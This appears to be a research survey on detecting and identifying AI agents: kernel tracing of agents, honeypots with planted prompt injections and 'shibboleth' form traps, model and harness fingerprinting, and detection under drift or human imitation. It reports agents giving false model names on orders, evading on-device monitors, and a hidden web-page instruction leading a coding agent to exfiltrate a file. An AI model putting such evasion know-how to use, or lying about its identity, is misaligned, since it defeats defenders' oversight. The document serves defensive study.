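On Linux, researchers have gone further with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to read an agent's messages just before encryption and just after decryption. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It links an action to a model's reply if a program started directly or indirectly by the agent performs the action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if a file name or command in the reply also appears in the action.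 A second language model then reviews the combined record.

In one trial, a coding agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The model reviewing them identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues describe only a few such cases, so the error rate is unknown.

An agent can also cause actions long after it has stopped. If it writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later, the system's scheduler will start the script, so the new process won't be a descendant of the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. The label passes to any file the agent writes, and from the file to any process that later opens it. In their trial, this let the researchers trace a connection made by a scheduled script back to the prompt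 in which it was requested.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for processes and files but doesn't read messages. It reproduced the expected chain of events in all 30 repeats of a prepared test, on each of two types of processor and with both of its methods of storing labels. The labels disappear when the computer restarts.

| System | Reads prompts and replies | Measured slowdown | How it knows what to follow |
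|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Yes | 0.4–4.9% | An administrator selects the agent |
| AgentLoupe | Yes | 4.5–8.0% | It recognises messages to and from a model |
| Agent-Warden | No | 0.2–3.5% | An administrator selects the agent |

The slowdown figures come from different tasks and computers. When Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight and AgentLoupe on the same tasks, AgentSight slowed the tasks by 1.7–4.5%. Part of the variation comes from the model and the network, whose response times vary.

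These systems are better suited to explaining what a known agent did than to discovering an unknown one. AgentLoupe comes closest to discovery because it looks for keywords in the message formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It could in principle recognise a model call through an unlisted relay, but Bao and colleagues didn't test this. Someone would also have to attach it to the encryption software that the unknown agent uses. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often its labels are wrong, and they note that it could link too many unrelated events to an agent.

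Official advice also tends to be written for agents an organisation already knows about. In July 2026, ASD recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and logs of agents' actions. An organisation can apply these measures to an agent it has deployed, but to apply them to an employee's private script, it has to find the script first.

### When the owner hides the agent

Most employees who use unapproved agents probably aren't trying to hide them, and Canale and Soulis designed their detector for those people. Somebody with administrator rights can turn the detector off, move the agent into a virtual machine or send its traffic through an unfamiliar service. Canale and Soulis say that a detector on the computer can't stop a determined local administrator from evading it.

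Kernel-level tracing has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues describe their observation points as "tamper-proof", but that holds only while the kernel and the monitoring software are outside the user's control. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel is trustworthy and the agent has no kernel-level privileges. An owner who can change the kernel or stop the monitor can break these assumptions, and the agent may be able to as well, since it acts with its user's permissions.

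Even a logged acknowledgement of Agent Detector's notice doesn't prove that a person read it, because any program running under the user's account, including an agent, could write the same log entry.

An organisation can make agents harder to hide by removing administrator rights from ordinary users and limiting which programs can run. It can also collect scan results centrally and investigate any computer that sends none for more than a day. Someone may have disabled the detector, or the computer may be switched off. These measures don't help with employees' personal laptops that the organisation doesn't manage, so for those it has to rely on what it can observe on its own network and servers.

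## Can a server under attack tell an AI intruder from a person or a script?

When an AI agent breaks into a server, its model and harness usually run somewhere else, so the server's owner sees only what the agent sends. The logs record what the intruder did, but often not whether a model, a person or a script chose the commands. Researchers have therefore built decoy servers that get intruders to reveal more about themselves. In laboratory tests, these decoys usually identified which model was behind an AI agent. Their ability to distinguish AI agents from human intruders is much less certain, because hardly anyone has tested them on intruders already known to be one or the other.

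### What the defender sees

A server can record network requests, login attempts, commands and the time between them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, notes that such records don't identify the model's vendor or the customer account behind an agent.

The commands can be ambiguous too. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a session from 27 June 2026 on a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts intruders and records what they do. The intruder logged in as the administrator, surveyed the hardware and left without downloading anything. The analyst concluded that the intruder was a bot checking whether the machine was worth using to mine cryptocurrency, but a person or an AI agent could have run the same commands.

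Typing rhythm, which is informative on web pages, is rarely available on a server. Many attacks use SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely and run commands. If an intruder opens a shell and types, the server normally receives each keystroke as it happens. But when Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026), in *Ghost Without Shell*, ran eleven SSH honeypots for fifteen days, only 0.10% of the 177,622 logged-in sessions were interactive. In 99.23%, the intruder sent requests without opening a shell. A defender can therefore usually time whole commands but not individual keystrokes.

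Keystroke research also tends to focus on other attacks. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), which doesn't cover AI agents, trains classifiers to tell human typing from the output of a device that poses as a keyboard, and tests them against increasingly realistic artificial timing.

### The two-part test

Palisade Research introduced the first honeypot for AI agents in October 2024. It relied on the assumptions that a script can't answer an unexpected question and that a person can't answer one as quickly as a model can.

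In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) modified Cowrie, an open-source program that imitates an SSH server, and ran it at ten network addresses in various countries. To attract intruders, they gave the servers sensitive-looking names, such as gov-defense-dev.il, and made sure search engines for exposed machines listed them.

They then planted instructions for AI models in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. For example, an intruder who asked for the system's version also received a note about a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A model or a person could work out that the key was "Washington", but a prewritten script would just run its next command. If the intruder answered, the honeypot asked for a poem about the intruder's original purpose and goals, to try to get an agent to reveal its instructions.

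The second part of the test measured response time. In the researchers' own trials, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer.

| Intruder | Answers the planted question | Responds within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | If it follows the instruction | Typically, in the 2024 trials |

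Neither part works alone. Most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds, so speed doesn't separate agents from scripts. A curious person may also answer the question.

### Fourteen suspects in 16.6 million interactions

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

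The dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions by December 2025, the latest month with a published count. Fourteen had passed the question test, and three of those had also passed the timing test. These fourteen attempts came from seven addresses, three of which produced ten of them, so fourteen is not the number of separate attackers.

These numbers are weak evidence of how common AI intruders were. Nobody knows the test's error rate, and if it wrongly flagged one interaction in a million, it would have produced about 17 false alarms, more than the number of suspects it found. It would also have missed any agent that ignored the planted text. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that the test may have missed advanced agents and lists measuring its accuracy as future work.

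### Why the test has aged

The threshold of 1.7 seconds fitted GPT-4o agents in 2024, but newer agents can be slower. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of an attack in which the model Kimi K3 had to write a series of short notes for a decoy and took about three to nine seconds over each. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recorded an intruder on another decoy and identified it as an AI agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder chose its first target within 348 milliseconds, but that its 94 actions took about eight seconds each on average. A rule based on the typical gap between commands could misclassify either agent as a person.

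Timing is still useful if the defender also considers how much the intruder wrote. Kimi K3 submitted one 62-word note 8.9 seconds after the decoy rejected its previous attempt. Nobody could compose and type that so quickly, though a person could paste a note that a chatbot had written.

Planted instructions have lost more of their effectiveness, because developers now train models to resist them. Pasquini and colleagues placed one in a decoy server, modelled on the same "important message" technique as the 2024 honeypot. It asked the intruder to send its model's name to a particular address. They tested two versions on five models, three times each, and none of the 30 runs produced the true name. In the 21 runs they analysed for signs of suspicion, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 the agent also called the server a honeypot or trap.

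The agents did send something, such as an empty message or a false name, to the address 27 times. The instruction failed to identify the model, but it might still help separate agents from scripts, which can't read the request. The experiment included no scripts, so it didn't test this. In *Let's Build Together*, Trent (2026) presents Drosera, an open-source honeypot that uses planted text to tell AI clients from ordinary bots, and asks readers to help find its mistakes.

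### Asking for information instead

Pasquini and colleagues instead propose decoys that require an intruder to supply information before it gets something it is seeking. They call these shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the pronunciation of one word revealed a speaker's origin. The trap uses a required field, as much real software does, rather than an instruction addressed to a model.

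One trap imitates an MCP server that holds passwords and access keys for electricity substations. An attack on it goes like this:

1. The agent tries to open a session. The server refuses until the agent names the model it uses.
2. The server rejects obvious placeholders, retired models and names in the wrong format. It never shows an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.
3. The agent asks for a substation's keys. The server first requires an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change. Each must have at least 80 characters, and the agent can't submit the same text twice.
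4. Once the server has accepted the last document, it releases the decoy keys.

This trap obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the same five models. No agent treated the required field as hostile during the attack.

*Stinging the Swarm* (Dell'Omo and Voltani, 2026) reports similar results from a decoy water-pump controller. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers asked captured agents who they were and what they wanted. Three of the four groups, including one with no orders to hide anything, revealed nothing genuine, and the fourth recited the cover story in its instructions. When the researchers presented the same questions as a diagnostic form or a device setting, the agents answered in 48% to 98% of cases, depending on the group.

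The proposed explanation is that rules about secrecy concern conversation, so a form doesn't trigger them. The evidence comes from only one model, a version of Llama 3.3 modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. In the main experiment, the agents also invented answers for the form's identity fields, such as "ABC Corporation", so an answer can show that something is filling in forms but not who sent it.

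### Discriminative power

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the intruder must supply something a gate. A gate is useful if different agents respond to it differently. They measure this by its discriminative power:

δ(g) = average of TV(P, Q) over all pairs of different agents

Here an agent means a particular combination of model and harness. P and Q are the probabilities with which the two agents in a pair give each possible response at gate g. TV is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between those probabilities and halves the result:

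TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a gate asks for a username. One agent enters "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another enters "admin" 20% of the time and "root" 80%. The distance between these two distributions is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If both agents were equally likely to be attacking, the best guess after seeing one username would be right 75% of the time.

A distance of 0 means that the two agents respond identically, so the gate cannot distinguish them. A distance of 1 means that their responses never overlap, so a single response is enough to tell them apart. Because δ is an average, a gate with a high δ can still fail to separate two closely related models.

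Nobody can calculate δ exactly for free text, because the possible responses are practically endless. The researchers estimated it by experiment instead. Claude Opus 5 designed a trap, and agents running five different models attacked it. Another AI agent then tried to sort recordings of the attacks by attacker. The researchers had the attackers interviewed about whether they had suspected a honeypot, and other agents used all this to revise the trap. The final test covered 15 models, including these five, which were the hardest to identify. Because the traps had been tuned on some of the models in the test, they might do worse on new ones.

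### Which model is attacking

The main test used 15 models and three general-purpose harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code. Each pairing of model and harness attacked each trap six times, with one of seven tasks chosen at random, such as collecting passwords or getting in unnoticed.

The simplest evidence was the name the agent gave. Agents often gave a false name at first, usually that of a retired model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 named six older models before itself. Thirteen of the 15 models in the main test claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The researchers therefore used the first name that was in the right format and not on a list of common false answers. This was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

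If an agent gave no usable name, a classifier examined its writing. It broke each text into fragments of two to five characters and gave more weight to fragments that were rare in other texts. It then compared the result with the average for each known model and picked the closest. A defender can add a new model with only a few recorded attacks by that model, without retraining the classifier.

The table shows how often each method identified the model. The ranges cover one test under familiar conditions, one with a task missing from the training data and one with a harness missing from it.

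| Trap | Name alone | Writing alone | Name, then writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Change desk, which approves requests from other agents | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not used | Not used |

The combined method averaged 90% accuracy, mainly because agents gave their own names when a form required it. Using writing alone was far more accurate than guessing, which would be right 7% of the time, but writing added only two or three percentage points to the combined method's accuracy.

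The classifier also always picks a known model, even if a person or an unfamiliar model wrote the notes. A defender could reject matches below a minimum similarity, but the paper doesn't test how well that would work.

### Which harness is attacking

The fourth trap identifies the harness and doesn't ask the intruder anything. It imitates a system that installs software on a group of servers, and its log contains three credentials. Some harnesses hide passwords and access tokens in a tool's output before the model can read them, each according to its own rules:

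| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Masked | Shown | Shown |
| Token in two parts | Masked | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Token in three parts | Masked | Masked | Shown | Shown |

Every harness shows the agent at least one credential, so the agent can continue the attack. If it tries to log in with a shortened token, the way the token was shortened indicates which harness the agent is using. If it uses the complete three-part token, the harness is probably OpenCode or Claude Code.

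The trap then tests how the harness runs commands. It leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses close the connection at their own time limit, while others let the command continue in the background and return control to the model, which may then send another request. The trap also prompts the agent to check several servers. If the checks overlap, the harness can run tool calls at the same time.

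These rules identified the correct harness in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. A strict rule determined the answer in 44% of runs and was never wrong. In another 47%, the answer depended on weaker evidence that the model could have changed, for example by setting its own time limit. Most failures involved very short sessions or models that made only one tool call at a time.

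The researchers wrote the rules before the test, using the source code of about twenty harnesses, so the rules can identify a harness that has never attacked the trap, at least until its developer changes the settings. The result for Claude Code is less certain because it ran only with Claude Opus 5, and some of the differences may come from the model rather than the harness.

### Agents with orders to lie

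An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tried this on the change desk with six models and one task. They told the agent not to reveal its model and to give another model's name instead.

The agents used the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy from names alone fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it treated any valid name as correct. Accuracy from writing alone barely changed, from 81% to 77%. Both writing-only figures are higher than the 51–54% in the main test, which covered all 15 models and every task.

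The researchers suggest accepting the model name an agent gives only if the defender already has writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models for which the defender had no samples. An attacker could name a model the defender is likely to have samples from, and the defender would accept it under this rule. The rule also stops unfamiliar models from identifying themselves, which is the main advantage of asking for a name. The researchers also didn't tell the agents to change their writing style.

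### Evidence from shell commands

Some intruders never fill in a form, but nearly all who get in run commands. Ediga and Chattopadhyay's *Trace* (2026) identifies the model family behind an attack from the shell commands the attacker runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right family in 98% of sessions.

But the test was much narrower than theirs. It used seven models in a single scenario that resembled a hacking competition, and the classifier had seen all seven before. Each model came from a different family, so the result can't show whether the classifier recognises a family or just that particular model.

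Testing only one scenario is also a problem because an agent's commands depend on the attacker's instructions as well as the model. In the main experiment of *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani told every agent to read data from the controller first and then write the highest values it could. All 2,400 agents began by reading, and about nine in ten of their write commands contained the same maximum value. The paper presents this as a recognisable pattern of attack, but other instructions would probably have produced a different pattern.

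### AI and human intruders in the same traffic

Most of these studies assume that the intruder is an AI agent and test methods for identifying which one. *Say Shibboleth* and *Stinging the Swarm* used only agents as attackers, and the browser study by Lugoloobi and colleagues used only agents as visitors. An accuracy of 90% in such a test doesn't measure how often the method would mistake a person for a model.

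The LLM Agent Honeypot received mixed traffic, but its visitors' true identities were unknown. A convincing test would need people, scripts and agents to attack the same decoy, with a record of which was which. It would also need people who use AI for part of the work, because someone who pastes a chatbot's text into a form would submit writing in a model's style even though a person decided what to do.

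Falling for bait doesn't prove that an intruder is an AI either. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a study of lures such as fake password files, in which human testers took the bait about 37% of the time. Some agents can also recognise decoys. In *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), the agents tested identified 19% of honeypots without special guidance and 97% when the prompt explained the known signs.

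A defender who mainly wants to stop an attack may not need to know what the intruder is. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, added fake pages and credentials to web applications. Anyone who used one, or sent an attack to a part of the site marked as risky, was moved to an isolated copy. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals have used, broke into 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the defence were valid.

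The system treats a person, a script and an agent alike, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem. But it needs to recognise the same intruder from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiment because each attacker had its own connection point. On a public website, an intruder could pass as a new visitor by changing its address or starting a new session.

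## How well does detection hold up when agents change or hide?

Most accuracy figures so far come from tests on agents that the detector had been trained on and that weren't trying to hide. Detectors often lose much of their accuracy when an agent gets a new harness, model or task. Retraining usually restores it, but that requires recordings known to come from the changed agent. A defender facing an unfamiliar agent has no such recordings, and detectors mostly did much worse in the few tests of that situation.

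### The limit on any detector

How well a detector can possibly work depends on how much agents' behaviour differs from people's. The total variation distance, which Pasquini and colleagues used to compare one model's responses with another's, also measures this difference, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. For any detector,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

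A detector can be treated as a list of the recordings it flags. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the probability that an agent produces a recording on the list, and its false positive rate is the probability that a person does. The limit holds because the total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities that any list can achieve.

Suppose the distance is 0.2 and a website accepts false alarms for 1% of people. It can then catch at most 21% of agents, whatever method it uses. To catch 90% of agents with the same false alarm rate, it would need a distance of at least 0.89.

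This limit comes from general statistics. In 2023, it became part of a debate about detecting AI-written text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used it to derive a ceiling on AUROC, where TV is the total variation distance:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

"Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" argued that reliable detection would become harder as language models got better at imitating human writing. It showed that the best possible detector's AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is limited by the statistical distance between human and AI text. At a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.68. In simplified tests, the distance shrank as models grew, but the paper acknowledges that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult.

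The same trend may not apply to browsing agents. The harness, rather than the model, produces the pointer jumps and near-instant typing that reveal many agents, so a better model in the same harness may not change either behavior. The distance also depends on what the observer records. It may be close to 0 for a website that records only the network address of an agent running on someone's own computer, and much larger for one that also records pointer movements.

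The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum distance from a detector's results. *Humanly* (2026) describes a writing tool that checks whether text was typed by hand. In an adversarial test, the tool caught 85% of agents without flagging any person. If those rates held more widely, the distance between agents like these and people would be at least 0.85.

### How evidence adds up

Even if no detector can do well on a single observation, one may do well on many. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this reply to the pessimistic argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. A social media account, for instance, may contain hundreds of posts. If people's and machines' posts differ at all, the distance between collections of independent posts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

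A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose some measurement, such as the length of a pause, follows a bell curve for both agents and people. The curves have the same width, but the agents' average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the noise, so the separation grows to 0.3√n standard deviations, and

AUROC = Φ(0.3√n / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

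| Independent measurements | AUROC | Agents caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 8% |
| 25 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 75% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, a detector misses a quarter of the agents if the website allows only 1% false alarms. If the difference between agents and other visitors were half as large, the detector would need four times as many measurements for the same result.

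The gain is smaller in practice because a visitor's actions are correlated. A visitor who pauses for a long time before one click will often do so before the next. If every pair of measurements in the example had a correlation of 0.1, 100 of them would provide only as much information as about nine independent ones. The AUROC would be 0.74 instead of 0.98, and even an unlimited number of measurements couldn't raise it above about 0.75.

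The detector that reaches these limits compares how likely a recording is to come from an agent with how likely it is to come from a person, so its designer must know how the agent behaves. The formulas describe the best possible result against a familiar agent. A defender who has never seen the agent will usually do worse.

### Fourteen models under changing conditions

The most thorough test of changed conditions is the model-identification study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The best F1 score for a single model was 0.96, but the average across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79 on each of the four sets of tasks.

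Evidence accumulated during a visit much as the theory predicts. The average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The rest of the visit added only 0.03.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time between training and testing:

| What changed | Models | Score from guessing | F1 after the change | F1 after training on both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
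| Nothing | 14 | 0.07 | 0.73–0.79 | – |
| Set of tasks, same website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.26–0.30 | Not reported |
| Harness | 6 | 0.17 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Software that runs the model | 3 | 0.33 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.94–0.97 |

Changing the harness affected detection most, because the classifier had learned to recognise combinations of model and harness rather than models alone. Changing the software that runs the model had much less effect, although the researchers tested this on only three models and didn't vary the hardware or its location.

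The averages don't show that detection failed almost completely in some cases. When the classifier was trained and tested on the same set of Wikipedia questions, its score for identifying Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was 0.91 on one set and 0.97 on the other. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other, its score was below 0.02 in both directions. A website that tested its classifier on only one kind of question would not have discovered this.

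More capable models were not consistently easier or harder to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.90. Across the 14 models tested, the correlation between capability and identifiability was only 0.14. This is weak evidence about the future, since the test covered few models and didn't compare them with people.

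### Random delays and fixed instructions

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested two ways of disrupting the classifier. One was to add random delays between an agent's actions, which sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy because it relied mainly on timing. After they retrained it on recordings with these delays, it recovered most of its accuracy on all four sets of tasks. The retrained classifier gave more weight to where agents clicked and what kinds of keys they pressed.

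In the other test, four models received fixed instructions on how to browse while shopping:

| Training data | F1 with original instructions | F1 with fixed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Fixed instructions | Not tested | 0.955 |
| Equal mixture | 0.889 | 0.910 |

The fixed instructions made the agents behave differently than they had in the training data, but didn't make the models behave alike. After retraining, the score was higher than before, possibly because a standard procedure reduced the variation between shopping tasks and made the differences between models clearer.

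Retraining took little computation. Training on all 14 models took about three seconds, and fewer than a third of the recordings were enough for nearly the best result. Collecting the recordings took much longer, about three days for the main dataset, and cost $2,890 in fees for commercial models.

The researchers could label every recording because they had run the agents themselves. A website's owner can do the same with any agent on the market, including new versions. Visits from an attacker's private harness may be in the website's logs, but the owner can't label them without knowing which ones they are. The recovery after retraining therefore helps defenders mainly when they can obtain the agent and run it.

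### Noticing an unfamiliar model

A detector could still help by flagging visits that match none of the agents it was trained on, so that somebody could investigate them and add the new agent to the training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest this use, but their results were uneven. When they left Seed-2.0-Lite out of the training data, the AUROC fell as low as 0.38, although the model was easy to identify after training. At that level, the detector scored a visit from this unknown model as more familiar than a visit from a known one in about 62% of comparisons.

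A very recognisable model can still be hard to notice as new, because the two tests measure different things. A classifier trained on examples of Seed-2.0-Lite can use whatever features separate that model from similar ones. Without those examples, it can only measure how well a visit fits the models it was trained on. If the new model resembles one of them on the features that matter most for telling the known models apart, the classifier will wrongly label it as that model with high confidence.

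*CAPTA* (2026), another method for identifying the model behind an agent, had much better results. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, it flagged 89.9% of the unknown cases and correctly identified 94.7% of the known ones. Its threshold was set to wrongly reject 5% of known cases. With only five known models and 20 unknown ones, it flagged at least 95.5% of unknown cases. Unknown models may be harder to flag when the set of known models is larger, because they are more likely to resemble one of them.

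A 5% error rate can still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 agent visits came from unknown models, these rates would give about 9 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. Both studies also compare AI models only with one another, so a method that recognises an unfamiliar model might also mistake an unusual person for one.

### Agents and people that change over time

Agents also change when developers update them, even if nobody is trying to hide them. The longest record of these changes comes from software projects, where coding agents submit code edits called commits. Many agents sign their commits, but users can often turn the signature off.

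In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They used agents' signatures to label commits by five agents, then removed the signatures and tested whether classifiers could still recognise the agents. The best AUROC was 0.859. Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change, rather than from the code. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people.

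When the researchers trained a classifier on earlier months and tested it on later ones, its AUROC for detecting GitHub's Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months. Fewer Copilot commits contained a standard template the classifier relied on. The score later recovered. Training on a longer history helped with Claude Code but not with Copilot, so a website or project can't assume that more old data will solve the problem.

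People's behaviour changes too. The median human commit message grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26. If this continued, a detector that relied on message length with a fixed threshold would gradually flag more people as agents.

Research on AI-written text shows how a new model release can affect detection. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained each detector only on a company's earlier models and tested it on the next one, with the detector set to flag 1% of human abstracts.

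For 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, the detector still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. It caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. A detector that had worked through several releases could therefore fail at the next, rather than losing accuracy steadily with age.

Training on every version did not solve the problem either. When the researchers ran 23 separate detectors, one for each version, 11.9% of the human abstracts triggered at least one. A single detector trained on all versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A new model may change an agent's clicks less than its vocabulary, but a harness update can change the clicks even when the model stays the same.

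### Can a detector recognise agents it has never seen?

A detector meant to work on any agent has to be tested on people and unfamiliar agents together. Wang and colleagues say FP-Agent was not designed to identify new agents as separate classes. Its accuracy fell even when familiar agents performed an unfamiliar task.

Horikawa and colleagues tested classifiers on commits, holding out one agent at a time along with every project in which it appeared. Their main classifier had an AUROC of 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. A classifier that used the words in the message and the code scored only 0.524 for Claude Code, barely better than guessing.

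Even with familiar agents, when agents made up their real share of commits (5.9%), at most 33% of flagged commits were labelled as an agent's work. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some unsigned commits may also come from agents. The researchers conclude that detection scores can help people decide which commits to review first but can't replace a signature.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four classifiers to separate people from ordinary bots, with no AI agents in the training data. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 visits by Claude using Chrome through Playwright.

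| Classifier | Agent visits mistaken for people |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| SAINT, a more complex neural network | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, a different method of combining decision trees | 0% |

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of an "agent" category. When they added one, the new classifiers caught every agent. But adding the category also meant training on recordings of the agent, which could explain the improvement by itself. The perfect score therefore applies only to agents seen in training. For an unfamiliar agent, the miss rates in the table are more relevant, and they range from zero to nearly two in five.

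XGBoost's success shows that traces of automation can carry over to a new agent. The researchers call the features it used, such as the absence of scroll events, coincidental and warn that they may be unreliable. Their later analysis found that the useful signal came from Playwright, not from the model's reasoning. The classifier did not need any of the four features they had designed to capture the rhythm of the model's reasoning pauses.

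Because many harnesses use Playwright, this signal could reveal agents that a website has never seen, but ordinary Playwright scripts might produce it too. The study can't show whether they do, because its 5,000 bots were simulated from statistical distributions instead of recorded from real scripts. The researchers did rule out the possibility that detection worked only because the humans were solving CAPTCHAs while the agent did other tasks. Detection remained perfect when they used only features that both kinds of recording shared.

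Canale and Soulis tested behavioural rules for office computers on both agents and real automation that resembles them. These rules also needed no examples of a particular agent, but only 69% and 71% of the programs they flagged in the main comparison were agents. Broad rules thus tend to catch ordinary automation along with unfamiliar agents, while trained classifiers tend to avoid those false alarms by learning details that may not apply to the next agent.

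Some methods need fewer examples to recognise a new agent. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) converts each pull request, a proposed change to a software project, into a point in a mathematical space where pull requests by the same agent lie close together. It treats a pull request far from every known cluster as the work of an unfamiliar agent, and it recognised these with an AUROC of 0.84. It can then add a new agent without retraining by averaging the positions of ten labelled pull requests.

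Ten examples may be easy to obtain for a new commercial product but may not exist for an agent built for a single operation. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to find AI systems that have escaped control, said that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment. Deployments would then have no shared signature to find. This is one person's assessment, and custom agents may still use common browsers, automation frameworks or model providers.

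### Agents that imitate people

Several studies in 2026 measured detection before and after researchers made agents act more like people. The results depend heavily on the detector.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, compared people with agents that operate phone apps. The table shows some of their results for social media apps. A result of 50% would be no better than guessing. Each row gives the result for a form of imitation that affected the trait or traits in that row.

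| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on time between actions | 88% | 53% |
| Rule based on length of taps | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Classifier using 24 features (SVM) | 98% | 96% |
| Classifier using 24 features (XGBoost) | 100% | 95% |

Imitation defeated simple rules that checked one trait, but had much less effect on classifiers that combined many. Choudhary and colleagues found an even more durable signal, and their classifiers caught every agent at all five levels of imitation across 2,299 recorded sessions. All those agents controlled the browser through Playwright, and the researchers expect agents that use other means of control to require different detection methods.

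*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports the opposite result. In each of two browser configurations, the published FP-Agent classifier labelled no sessions as human before imitation and all 30 as human afterwards. A classifier's ability to detect one form of imitation is therefore weak evidence that it can detect another.

### Will imitation win?

Agents may be able to evade detection by imitating people. Under the total variation limit, if an agent's behaviour becomes statistically identical to a person's, no detector that relies on that behaviour can do better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues argue mathematically that agents' touch movements can approach this point. Developers can also test an agent against a published detector as often as they like, and they need to defeat only the detectors their agent will encounter.

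The opposing argument is that imitating people slows an agent down. An agent that typed at the speed of the students in the FP-Agent study would be many times slower than Browser Use. A single user might not mind the wait, especially since some of the phone agents already took 5 to 10 seconds between actions. But an operator running thousands of visits would have to pay for much more computing time or accept fewer visits.

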